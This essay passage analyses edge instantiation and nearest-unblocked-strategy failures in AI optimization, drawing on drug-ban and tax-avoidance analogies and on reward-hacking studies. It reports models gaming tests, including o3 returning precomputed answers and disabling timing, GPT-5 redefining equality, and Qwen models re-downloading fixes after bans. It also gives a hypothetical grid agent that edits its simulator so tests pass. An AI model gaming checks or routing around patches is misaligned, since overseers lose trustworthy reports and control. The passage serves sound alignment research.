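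In a harder example, Armstrong asked whether a robot told not to break vases, vacuum the cat, use bleach on paintings or obey a drunk person's orders could infer that it must not imprison small children. He left open whether any set of examples would be deep enough for an AI to deduce most of the other bans people would want, and whether it could do so without simply learning to manipulate the human. He later commented under the post that he didn't really agree with it any more, but didn't say there which ideas he had given up.

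Arbital responds to the suggestion that an AI should "just generalize" by arguing that "poisonous", a single word to a person, describes an enormously complicated set of molecules. The word seems simple only because human thought has already reduced that variety to a scale that matters to people. "Low-value" is a similar word. If an AI had complete values, its programmers could tell it to do X but not in any low-value way, and this one instruction would rule out every similar harmful option. Without complete values, hand-labeled examples would be unlikely to teach it every way an option can go wrong.

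This answer is strongest for a system that knows little beyond its examples. Another of Armstrong's readers observed that a child whose grandfather yells at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things. The child already knows a lot about vases, shops and grandfathers, so one scolding is enough to bring the right rule to mind. An AI that had learned as much about people from other sources would also need far fewer bans, if its goal used that knowledge. Generalizing from bans is a way of learning values, so it can be only as reliable as that learning.

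### A wargame and the opioid market

A comment on Armstrong's post describes an early attempt to patch the behavior of an actual AI program. Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each side to hold back part of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko's search led to fleets that used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The tournament's directors disliked the tactic and slowed the exchange from 1982 onward. By Lenat's account, their changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole involved having a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

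Arbital's own evidence comes from people. When a law bans a profitable strategy, people who care only about the letter of the law often switch to one that barely complies. Arbital concedes that people obeying laws are poor analogies for mathematical algorithms. But the three conditions also hold for drug sellers and tax advisers, who choose actions by their consequences, in rich domains, under laws that define the harm only roughly.

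New psychoactive substances are drugs that typically reach the market before international treaties cover them. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026) had received reports of 1,525 such substances by August 2026, including 110 first reported in 2025 or 2026. On average, a new substance lasts less than two years in a national market. These totals do not show that bans cause new drugs to appear, since sellers might introduce them anyway. The order in which synthetic opioids appeared is better evidence.

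In May 2019, China banned all fentanyl-related substances as a class. According to the Colombo Plan's *Emergence of orphine class of synthetic opioids*, producers there switched to nitazenes, another family of strong opioids, later that year. China listed some nitazenes individually in July 2024, but officials told China Daily that substitutes had appeared despite the controls, and China banned the whole family from 1 July 2025. By then UNODC (2025) had recorded at least 30 nitazenes, and the class ban avoided the need to list each one.

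The ban seems to have worked on nitazenes. In the United States, the forensic laboratory CFSRE (2026) found them less often after the Chinese announcement. Over the same period, it found drugs from a third family, the orphines, more often, especially cychlorphine, which is about ten times as potent as fentanyl in laboratory tests. The European Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), counted 18 seizures of cychlorphine in 2024 and 142 in 2025. In Latvia, tests found cychlorphine in 10 of 181 used syringes collected in late 2024 and in 111 of 200 collected a year later.

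EUDA suggests only that the nitazene ban may explain part of the increase. Cychlorphine was probably on the European market by June 2024, a year before China banned nitazenes as a class, and UNODC's *The emerging threat of cychlorphine* (2026) also dates its rise from 2024. The class ban therefore cannot explain why anyone first made the drug, but it could explain why it spread so quickly afterward. This would fit the mechanism well, because a ban doesn't have to lead to the invention of a new option if a slightly less attractive one is already available.

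The orphines also help clarify what "similar" means. UNODC describes them as structurally distinct from both fentanyls and nitazenes, so a chemist might not call them similar. But they act on the same opioid receptor, which is what matters to the people who buy and sell them. A ban based on chemical structure can cover an entire family of drugs and still miss the option with the most similar effect.

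### A ban defined by effect

The United Kingdom tried to avoid this weakness with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. The act bans producing or supplying any psychoactive substance for human consumption unless the law exempts it, so the exemptions amount to an approved list. One of its stated aims was to end the "cat and mouse" game in which slightly altered drugs appeared after each new control.

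The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that at least 332 retailers had stopped selling these drugs, open sale had largely disappeared, and use among adults had fallen considerably, mostly among people aged 16 to 24. But street dealers had become the main source, and use of synthetic cannabinoids remained high among prisoners and homeless people. Because the act applied to the whole country at once, the review had no comparison group and could not prove that the act had caused these changes.

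New substances also continued to appear, although the evidence came from a small number of samples. The Home Office suggests that manufacturers may still be designing drugs to avoid the heavier penalties of an older law, the Misuse of Drugs Act, or to evade the laws of other countries. In either case, changing a drug's chemistry did not get it around the blanket ban. Dealers who kept selling were breaking the ban, so the problem was its enforcement rather than its wording.

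### From gold bars to a general rule

British tax law has a longer record of bans on single items. After 1985, employers had to pay National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, on an employee's earnings with no upper limit. Payments in kind were exempt. According to *EIM12000*, a page in the manual of the tax authority, HMRC, some employers therefore began to pay staff in assets that were easy to turn into cash. The government removed the exemption for specific assets as it discovered them, and employers moved from unit trusts and gold bars to fine wines, platinum sponge and oriental carpets.

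According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1997), the record of Parliament, the government brought in a wide range of financial instruments in 1991, gold bullion and other traded commodities in 1993, and gemstones and duty-free alcohol in 1994. It added a broader category in 1995, any asset for which trading arrangements existed, and shares in the employer's own company in December 1996.

A still broader rule, covering assets readily convertible into cash, took effect in 1998. Employers and their advisers moved on to more complex schemes, including one that paid a bonus as dividends on shares in a company set up for the purpose. In a statement printed in Hansard (2004), the minister responsible for tax admitted that the government could not always anticipate the ingenuity of the avoidance industry. She announced that the government would close any future scheme of this kind by legislation,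 backdated to the day of her statement if necessary.

Parliament went further in 2013 and passed a general anti-abuse rule. HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) explains that the rule contains no list of forbidden schemes. It applies to arrangements made largely to gain a tax advantage if they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Parliament also kept the specific prohibitions, and HMRC still relies on them in many cases.

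The first case to reach the rule's advisory panel involved a company that paid for about £300,000 worth of gold for two directors, who sold it immediately and promised to pay at least as much into an employee trust later. The scheme depended on a gap in a 2011 anti-avoidance law, which granted tax relief in two similar situations but excluded tax avoidance schemes from only one of them. In its *Opinion Notice* (2017), the GAAR Advisory Panel concluded that the steps were contrived and not a reasonable course of action. The general rule could thus apply to a scheme that the 2011 law did not cover, even though nobody had described the scheme in advance.

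Canada has had a general rule for longer, since 1988, with more mixed results. One of the rule's purposes was to end the "action and reaction" between specific tax measures and the professionals who worked around them. In a 2022 consultation paper, *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, Canada's finance department called the rule reasonably effective but admitted that it had not achieved this aim. The tax authority had applied the rule in more than 1,300 of the roughly 1,600 cases it had considered by March 2021. But the rule did not cover transactions with a mainly commercial purpose. A judge found that Loblaw Financial had misused the tax law but thought the rule would not apply, because the company had entered into the transactions chiefly to make money.

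The drug and tax cases both suggest that people move to neighboring options, and that a rule aimed at a ban's purpose works better than a list of banned options. The tax rules work in large part because the officials, panel members and judges who apply them already understand what a tax law is for. An AI told to do nothing unreasonable would need a similar understanding, or a supervisor who had it and could keep up with the AI. AI developers have one advantage over lawmakers, because they can try to change their system's goals, while a government can only make tax avoidance less profitable.

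### Would anyone build a patched maximizer?

Paul Christiano, who also wrote for Arbital, raised a different objection in the comments on Arbital's page. He agreed that a system told to maximize something except where an improvised penalty applies "looks totally doomed", so he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build one. Reasonable people would work on designs that could succeed, or that fail for subtler reasons. He saw the heroin story as an argument against giving an AI any directly defined goal. People who want to maximize something they can't define would have to build a system that doesn't work by maximizing a defined goal. He added that AI researchers who dismiss the problem may doubt that sophisticated AI will work by pursuing explicit goals.

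Yudkowsky had trouble finding where he and Christiano disagreed. He suggested it might be over whether the advanced AI systems that matter will either choose actions by their consequences or otherwise maximize something over a rich space of options. He thought they would. He expected Christiano to cite his own proposal for approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that these too would turn out to maximize something over a rich space once the design was worked out in detail. He also agreed to edit the article to make clear that the problem depends on such a search, in a domain where nobody can specify values precisely.

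Christiano's objection works well against the crude design in the heroin story, but an AI can have the same problem without an explicit formula. If it searches for the action its overseer would rate most highly, options similar to a rejected one can still meet that criterion. For example, if the overseer rejects one flattering but misleading plan, the next plan may mislead in a way the overseer fails to notice. Developers patch real systems too. One of Armstrong's readers mentioned that they already adjusted chatbots with clumsy patches, such as a ban on a particular word.

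## Do trained AI systems show either pattern?

Researchers can test for edge instantiation by giving a system a proxy for the real goal, optimizing the proxy harder, and measuring what happens to the real goal. Many experiments do this. Few so far have tested for nearest unblocked strategies, which requires blocking an exploit and seeing what the system does next, although developers training coding models have encountered such strategies without planning to.

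### Pushing a learned reward too far

Measuring how far a reward model can safely be optimized requires the true scores of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

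The researchers tried two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself by strengthening behavior that earns reward. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The curves have simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started, and count the gold score from zero at the start. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method:

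- For best-of-n, the gold score is d(α − βd). It peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance.
- For reinforcement learning, the gold score is d(α − β log d). It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, because best-of-n searches close to the original model, and sixty times as many samples only moves d from about 2.4 to 3.2.

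If the proxy's only errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would never have fallen. Larger proxies and more training data both helped. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for the amount of data, which a developer would most want when deciding how many ratings to buy.

The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for true quality. Models trained with these methods tend to exploit the length of an answer, a simple feature that correlates with good ratings. In a small test of patching, correcting for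 length did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

These experiments are good evidence for Goodhart's curse. They are weaker evidence for edge instantiation because they measure average scores, which reveal little about whether the winning answers were extreme cases. The gold model is also a network and makes its own errors in predicting what people want.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

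Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations: highway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They tested nine flawed proxies across these simulations and increased the size of the agents' networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. In five of the nine cases, larger agents did worse on the true goal. In four of those five, the agents switched abruptly to a different kind of behavior at a particular size.

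In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small agents steered a car from a ramp onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger agents kept the car stopped on the ramp. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose ten cars are driving at 30 meters per second and merging would slow all eleven to 25. The average speed would be 25 if the car merged, but about 27 (300/11) if it stayed on the ramp. Stopping the car therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though its passengers never finish their commute.

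This is edge instantiation on a small scale. The proxy left out one car's journey, and the agent reduced that car's speed as far as possible, as we would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. In another example, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in Riverraid for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

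The nine cases also bear on whether an AI needs complete values. Four of the proxies counted the right things but gave one of them too little weight, and larger agents did harm in only one of these. The other five replaced a goal with something else, left one out or measured it in too few places, and larger agents did harm in four. Nine hand-built cases are too few to settle anything, and training the agent for longer did harm an underweighted goal in Riverraid. Still, larger agents did harm more often when the goal had a gap than when it had a wrong weight, as the theory suggests.

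A more capable optimizer may not always do more damage. When Gao and colleagues replaced their language model with one five times larger, its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores hardly changed. Perhaps the larger model had no new kinds of options. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, harm began when the agent could find a different strategy.

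### Reward hacking in current models

Since 2025, most of the evidence has come from language models that write and run software. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. Measured rates range from zero to 100 percent, and much of that variation comes from differences in test design.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks the rate was more than 43 times higher, or above 30 percent, and on one of these tasks o3 hacked in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher partly because o3 could read the entire scoring function there. When one task asked for a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer the scoring system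 had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks that can be passed only by cheating. They altered the tests in two standard collections of problems to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. On bug fixes in real software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of tasks when one test had a wrong expected value and on 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong expected value, it cheated on only 2.9 percent.

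Models exploit weaknesses in their tests less often when they can complete the task properly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks of this kind, in an ordinary testing setup with ordinary weaknesses. Two Claude models never exploited the weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate, at 13.9 percent. Another model built on the same base model, but trained mostly on examples, had a rate of 0.6 percent. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it suggests that optimizing for a score is a cause.

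*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven leading agents on artificial machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Judges counted 57.1 percent of their runs as reward hacking, and the agents often submitted results they had recognized as invalid.

Newer models still engage in reward hacking. Rogero's (2026) survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80 percent of the time on an early version of one set of tasks. The survey also cites an audit by the software company Cursor, which found that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful bug fixes came from looking up a known solution. Rogero calls the results mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. Two of the studies in the survey found that they generally do, with exceptions for one company's models, and another found the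 opposite.

Difficulty has mixed effects too. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the exploits unchanged, all 13 models hacked more, including the two that hadn't hacked at all before. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. They suggest that cheating in a complicated program still requires understanding the code. Both results make sense if cheating depends on how hard the exploit is compared with the honest solution.

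Not all of this is edge instantiation. The program that o3 wrote comes close, because the fastest possible program computes nothing. Looking up a published bug fix produces an ordinary repair, but the testers object to how the model got it. Reward hacking shows that models find high-scoring options their designers overlooked, and only some of those options are extreme.

### What happens when someone blocks an exploit?

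The ideal test of nearest unblocked strategies would remove one exploit and then count how often the same model did the task as intended, stopped, or used a different exploit. Few studies come close to this. Several changed the instructions or the environment and measured the effect on the overall rate of hacking.

| Study | Change | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Adding "Please do not cheat" | o3 | 80% | 80% |
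| METR | Asking for methods the designer likely intended | o3 | 80% | 95% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Strict instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Permission to stop and call a human | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Permission to stop and call a human | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Thaman | Closing many weaknesses at once | 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% |

METR ran each version of its prompt only 20 times, so the rise to 95 percent represents three extra runs. The more important result is that the requests had so little effect. This was disobedience rather than substitution, because the original exploit was still available. The strict instructions that worked so well on GPT-5 told it to stop and explain any faulty test, and permission to stop had a similar effect on longer tasks. Models often took an acceptable way out when they had one, but the same permission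 had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Zhong and colleagues came closer to a direct test by making the test files read-only. Every prompt had already forbidden models to edit the tests, and some models had found ways to cheat without doing so. GPT-5, for instance, wrote a value that counted as equal to any text it was compared with, so two contradictory tests both passed. Locking the files stopped the editing and helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing. Models still wrote special cases for particular tests and redefined equality. That fits the pattern, but an increase in these tricks would be stronger evidence, because some models already used them before the files were locked. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but somewhat reduced honest performance.

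Thaman's results count against simple substitution. Closing many weaknesses at once cut exploits by almost nine-tenths, while the rate of successful work stayed at about 83 percent. In one task, o3 had copied its answers from a folder of data meant for the grader. With the folder gone, it searched the log files and solved the task honestly. Protecting the grading system alone reduced exploits by 41.5 percent, and restricting access to files alone reduced them by 36.9 percent. If the models had just moved to the next exploit, closing one route would have left the total about the same. However, fixed rules identified the exploits, and they could have missed an unfamiliar substitute.

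Substitution shows up much more clearly during training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model learning to repair real software by reinforcement learning. Copies of software projects can contain later changes, including the correct repair, so the Qwen team removed the links and labels that led to them. Later in training, the model began reconnecting its copy to the website GitHub or downloading the project again with other commands. The team could not cut off network access because legitimate tasks required it, so they blocked any command that combined a link to a project with one of several words used for network access, and told the model what it had done wrong. When they inspected the records after that, they found that the hacking had effectively disappeared.

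This matches Arbital's heroin story fairly well, except that a broader ban seems to have been enough. Without a comparison run, we can't tell whether the model would have found the new routes anyway. Someone reading records can also miss things.

Other developers had less trouble. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), attempts to read future history grew during an experimental training run, but repeated checks found no reward hacking after a standard repair of the environment. For a later model, described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the same developers used an agent whose only job was to attack the training environments, and they kept making repairs until it could no longer find a working exploit.

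There can be many neighboring routes even in this narrow setting. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) catalogs ways coding models look for a known fix, including fetching it over the network, reading a leftover branch of the project's history, and searching the project's storage for deleted fragments. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) set one model to exploit a grading system and another to repair it, and each repair exposed exploits that had not been visible before. Because the first model was instructed to find exploits, this measures how many options remain but does not measure how readily a model would choose them on its own.

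*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) comes closest to the experiment needed to test the theory. It trained models in simulations of rule systems, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, and added a patch whenever a model exploited a loophole. In five simulations that ran for 100 rounds, the models kept finding loopholes to the end. Many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, so later outputs often kept the same underlying exploit while complying with the patch's wording. The patches still had some effect, since scores peaked early and these later variants scored low.

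The theory would predict the difference between these results. In Thaman's tests, the models had finished training and got no further reward for finding a way around the changed environment. In the Qwen and patching experiments, training continued after each patch and strengthened any new exploit that worked. A ban seems most likely to produce a near copy of the banned behavior when some process is still searching for a higher score. Rogero reports a similar case at OpenAI. The company closed a weakness that its models had used to coordinate with one another and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

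### Runaway behavior with nothing to gain

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models drift into maximizing on tasks where more is not better. It used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple simulations, with 10 trials of 100 steps for each model. The tasks were to keep one quantity near a target, keep two quantities near their targets, balance two goods with diminishing returns, and harvest a renewable resource.

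Both models handled the single target well. With two targets, they often behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one quantity far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini increased its additions at almost every step until the quantity was nearly 11,000 above a target of 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked to balance two goods, put all ten units into the same good at every step from the eleventh onward. A hint about the need for balance improved results but didn't end the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't give an overall rate of runaway maximizing, but they report that it recurred in the tasks with two objectives and that some trials went well throughout.

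This isn't edge instantiation, though it looks similar, because a good optimizer of these scores would have stayed balanced. The models saw every reward and penalty, and the extreme behavior scored terribly. Near the end of the GPT-4o mini trial, adding 320 units earned 320 points while the penalty for overshooting was more than 100,000. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's last step, the ten units earned about 0.9 points against a penalty of 460 for imbalance. Adding them to the neglected good instead would have earned about 6 points and reduced the penalty.

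The most likely explanation that Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider is that the models started copying their own recent actions. On the harvesting task, GPT-4o mini took too little and cycled pointlessly between the same few amounts, which is hard to explain as a tendency to maximize. So a system can end at an extreme without searching for one. A complete goal would not have helped here, since the models had already been given one. Both models are also old and small by the standards of 2026.

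### Are failures purposeful or erratic?

Edge instantiation assumes a system that pursues the wrong thing consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of current models. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter around that average. They call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors are pure scatter.

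The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from scatter. This held even between a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as consistent or more erratic on the hardest ones.

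Error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when error from both bias and variance falls. If a small model has 10 units of error from bias and 10 from variance, its incoherence is 50 percent. A larger model with 2 units from bias and 4 from variance has an incoherence of 67 percent, even though it makes far fewer consistent errors.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal steadily. But they believe that their tasks had no serious flaws in the training objective, and they worry that where the objective is flawed, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. This qualification matters more for edge instantiation than their conclusion does, because their tasks leave out the condition under which the two patterns should appear.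 In *ImpossibleBench*, where the score and the instructions conflict, GPT-5 and o3 used four different methods of cheating, all of which had the effect of passing the tests.

### From test environments to a world-optimizer

All of these systems worked on narrow tasks, for limited periods, with a score that someone else computed. Within those limits, the experiments show that both mechanisms operate in trained systems. As Bostrom expected, a model can also describe what its users wanted and still do something else.

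The experiments can't show how bad the outcome would be if a system acted on the whole world. That depends on how badly the things its goal omits can be damaged, and in a coding test the damage is usually to a program or a benchmark score. The successful repairs also don't carry over easily, because the Qwen team could read its model's commands and block a recognizable group of them, and nobody has a comparable list of the ways to act on the world. A record of good behavior may not carry over either, since the agents in the traffic simulation merged properly until they reached a certain size.

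Most of these cases also differ from a world-optimizer in that the training process did much of the searching, and the finished model carried over what had worked. METR notes that the models in its evaluations received no reward for their scores. A world-optimizer would itself keep searching for ways to raise its score, over long chains of action. Hägele and colleagues found that current models are most erratic over such long chains, which is a reason to doubt that today's training methods will readily produce a world-optimizer. The finding offers much less reassurance about what such a system would do if built, because any system able to optimize the world would already have overcome that erratic behavior.

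## Does an unbounded optimizer therefore need complete values?

Experiments on narrow tasks can't settle what a world-optimizer would do with an incomplete goal, so the case for complete values depends on an argument. It has six premises:

1. The AI searches a very wide range of options and takes the one that scores highest on its goal.
2. The highest-scoring options tend to be extreme.
3. The goal leaves out something that people value.
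4. The extreme options damage what the goal leaves out, usually by using up the same resources.
5. The damage can be bad enough to ruin the outcome as a whole.
6. Nobody stops the AI or corrects its goal in time.

If all six premises are true, the AI ruins the outcome. Complete values would make premise 3 false. The claim that an unbounded optimizer needs complete values means that builders cannot make any of the other five false.

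Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems support premises 2 and 4 where resources are limited. Premise 5, the fragility of value, is false for minor values such as a preference about carpet color. The argument therefore requires only that the goal include whatever would be disastrous to lose, which is difficult because nobody has a reliable list of those things.

### Four ways out

Yudkowsky lists four ways to avoid edge instantiation, and complete values are only one of them. Another, limited optimization, challenges premise 1. The system would have to limit its optimization at every stage of its thinking, because a single stage that picks the top-ranked plan can bring back the extreme option.

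Low impact is a challenge to premise 4. The AI would prefer plans with smaller effects on anything people regard as important, including many things they don't particularly value. Its designers would not have to specify how good or bad each change is, but they would still have to define what counts as a change, and Yudkowsky knew of no plausible formula for this. Low impact would also not prevent every failure, because a strange object that technically meets an order may be useless to the person who ordered it even if it disturbs nothing else.

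The last entry on the list is simply "some other escape route". Correction by people, which attacks premise 6, is the most obvious candidate.

### What "unbounded" rules out

Whether an unbounded optimizer can use these alternatives depends partly on what "unbounded" means. If it describes only how hard the system searches, it rules out only limited optimization. An AI could still search without restraint for the plan that best combines finishing the task with having a small impact, or in pursuit of a goal that people revise every week.

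If "unbounded" also means that the system has no limit on the scope of its effects, as in the definition of a world-optimizer, that rules out low impact too. Correction is still possible, because an AI with no set limits may have an overseer who can switch it off. Complete values become the only named option left only if "unbounded" also means that nobody can stop or redirect the system. The claim that the system needs complete values is then close to true by definition, because a system that nothing limits and nobody can correct will do whatever its goal favors, so the goal needs to include everything important.

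Builders can still use this version to see what they risk by removing each safeguard. It doesn't show that a very capable AI must be unbounded in all three ways. A stronger claim would need evidence that the safeguards fail when capability is high enough, and most of the disagreement is about whether they do.

### How much would a designer have to say?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to calculate how much information a safe goal must contain. In their model, a designer gives an AI a goal, the AI learns how the world works, and it then chooses the policy (a complete plan of behavior) with the highest expected score. The model represents what people truly want as a function that gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer can't write this function down, so the AI's goal is a proxy for it, which might come from computer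 code, human ratings or a written constitution. The proxy is "consequentialist" in the sense that it scores outcomes without regard to how the AI brought them about.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance:

- The contemporary value is the best expected result from a policy chosen with no information about the world or about what people want.
- The primordial value is the best expected result from an AI that understands the world perfectly but pursues a goal containing no information about what people want.

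A humanoid robot shows why the contemporary value might be much higher. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, doing neither good nor harm. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would be competent enough to rearrange the world to suit that goal, and would do so, which would probably be a disaster. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which they place between the two baselines.

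They also describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a goal based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could rule out this plan after noticing it, but as with the heroin-giving AI that programmers kept patching, there are too many such plans to list in advance.

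Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about people's true values, if the AI is to reach the safety threshold on average:

minimum bits = (1/p) × [t log₂(t/f) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − f))]

Here t is the safety threshold. The floor, f, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. The attainability, p, is calculated for the outcome that is easiest to bring about. It is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about that outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. The quantity in square brackets is a KL divergence, the same measure as in the reward model experiments.

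Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the floor is 0.001 and the attainability is one in a billion. The bracket comes to about 3.98 bits, so the designer must supply about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

A simplified version of the proof shows why the two factors multiply. In it, every outcome is either good or bad, one in a thousand is good, and outcomes fall at random into a billion groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to fix the goal before anyone knows which group that is, and the AI will then take the highest-scoring outcome in it. To reach an average of 0.5, the goal must therefore rank a good outcome first in about half the groups. That takes about 4 bits per group, and getting one group right doesn't help with any other. Attainability matters because the designer has to plan for a billion possible situations.

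The result is very sensitive to attainability and much less sensitive to the other two numbers:

| Threshold | Floor | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 40 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | half a megabyte |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a billion | half a gigabyte |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 in a billion | 66 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 10^−30 | 1 in a billion | 6 gigabytes |
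| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a trillion | half a terabyte |

Any phone can store half a gigabyte of data, but that would be a lot to collect from people one judgment at a time. A choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion choices, or 40,000 times the number of labeled pairs that Gao and colleagues used.

Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure for their coding agent. In their example, an outcome is everything the agent will ever observe, including requests, data and logs, and writing one down might take terabytes. A sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes, so the plan could take up a billion terabytes, two trillion times the half gigabyte above.

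This estimate seems too high. The theorem counts the bits needed to pick out a good outcome, which depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long a full description would be. If one outcome in a thousand is good, about ten bits are enough to pick one out, even if describing it fully would take terabytes. Terabytes would be the right figure only if good outcomes were so rare that identifying one meant specifying nearly all of its details.

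### Unrelated outcomes and a goal fixed in advance

Theorem 1 assumes that the value of each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a much stronger assumption than the complexity of value. In Arbital's illustration, an exact description of worthwhile happiness is 1,000 bytes long, or 8,000 bits. If all human values had a description of that length, 8,000 bits would always be enough, which is 500,000 times less than the minimum in the worked case. This is consistent with the theorem, because its assumption excludes any such description. But real values have many regularities, so somebody who knows that people in Paris don't want to be burned alive can make a good guess about people in Rome.

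Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer Theorem 2 as a partial answer. It divides the outcomes into cells of equally good outcomes, and the AI knows where the boundaries are. A judgment about one outcome therefore applies to its whole cell but gives no information about other cells. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now means the chance of reaching some outcome in a given cell.

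Larger cells should be easier to reach, which would lower the minimum. The paper suggests the drop would probably be small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. It shows that grouping changes nothing in a world without randomness if all outcomes within a cell are equally attainable.

That special case is a weak basis for the conclusion. Most people with some money could arrange a trip to Paris, but nobody could arrange one in which every footstep and raindrop follows a script. If one cell of good outcomes were attainable in one case out of ten, the minimum would drop to 40 bits. But a cell broad enough to be easy to reach probably contains some terrible outcomes. For example, "everyone is alive and healthy" includes a world where everyone lives in a comfortable prison. Real values lie somewhere between these extremes, and the theorems don't determine where.

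In the model, the designer must also fix the goal before the AI learns about the world, which is why the designer needs a contingency plan at all. If the AI could first find out which outcomes are attainable and then ask, the designer would face one group of outcomes instead of a billion, and the minimum in the worked case would fall from 4 billion bits to 4 bits. Marklund and colleagues call this kind of continual learning a promising remedy. The AI could ask people questions, accept feedback as it acts, and learn about their wishes from the world around it, but it would also have to keep accepting the answers.

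Even if every assumption held, the theorem would not show that values must be complete. In the model, a full account of what people want is infinitely long when there are infinitely many outcomes, so a goal containing 4 billion bits of it would still omit nearly everything. The theorem gives an amount of information that is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that a goal with that much is safe.

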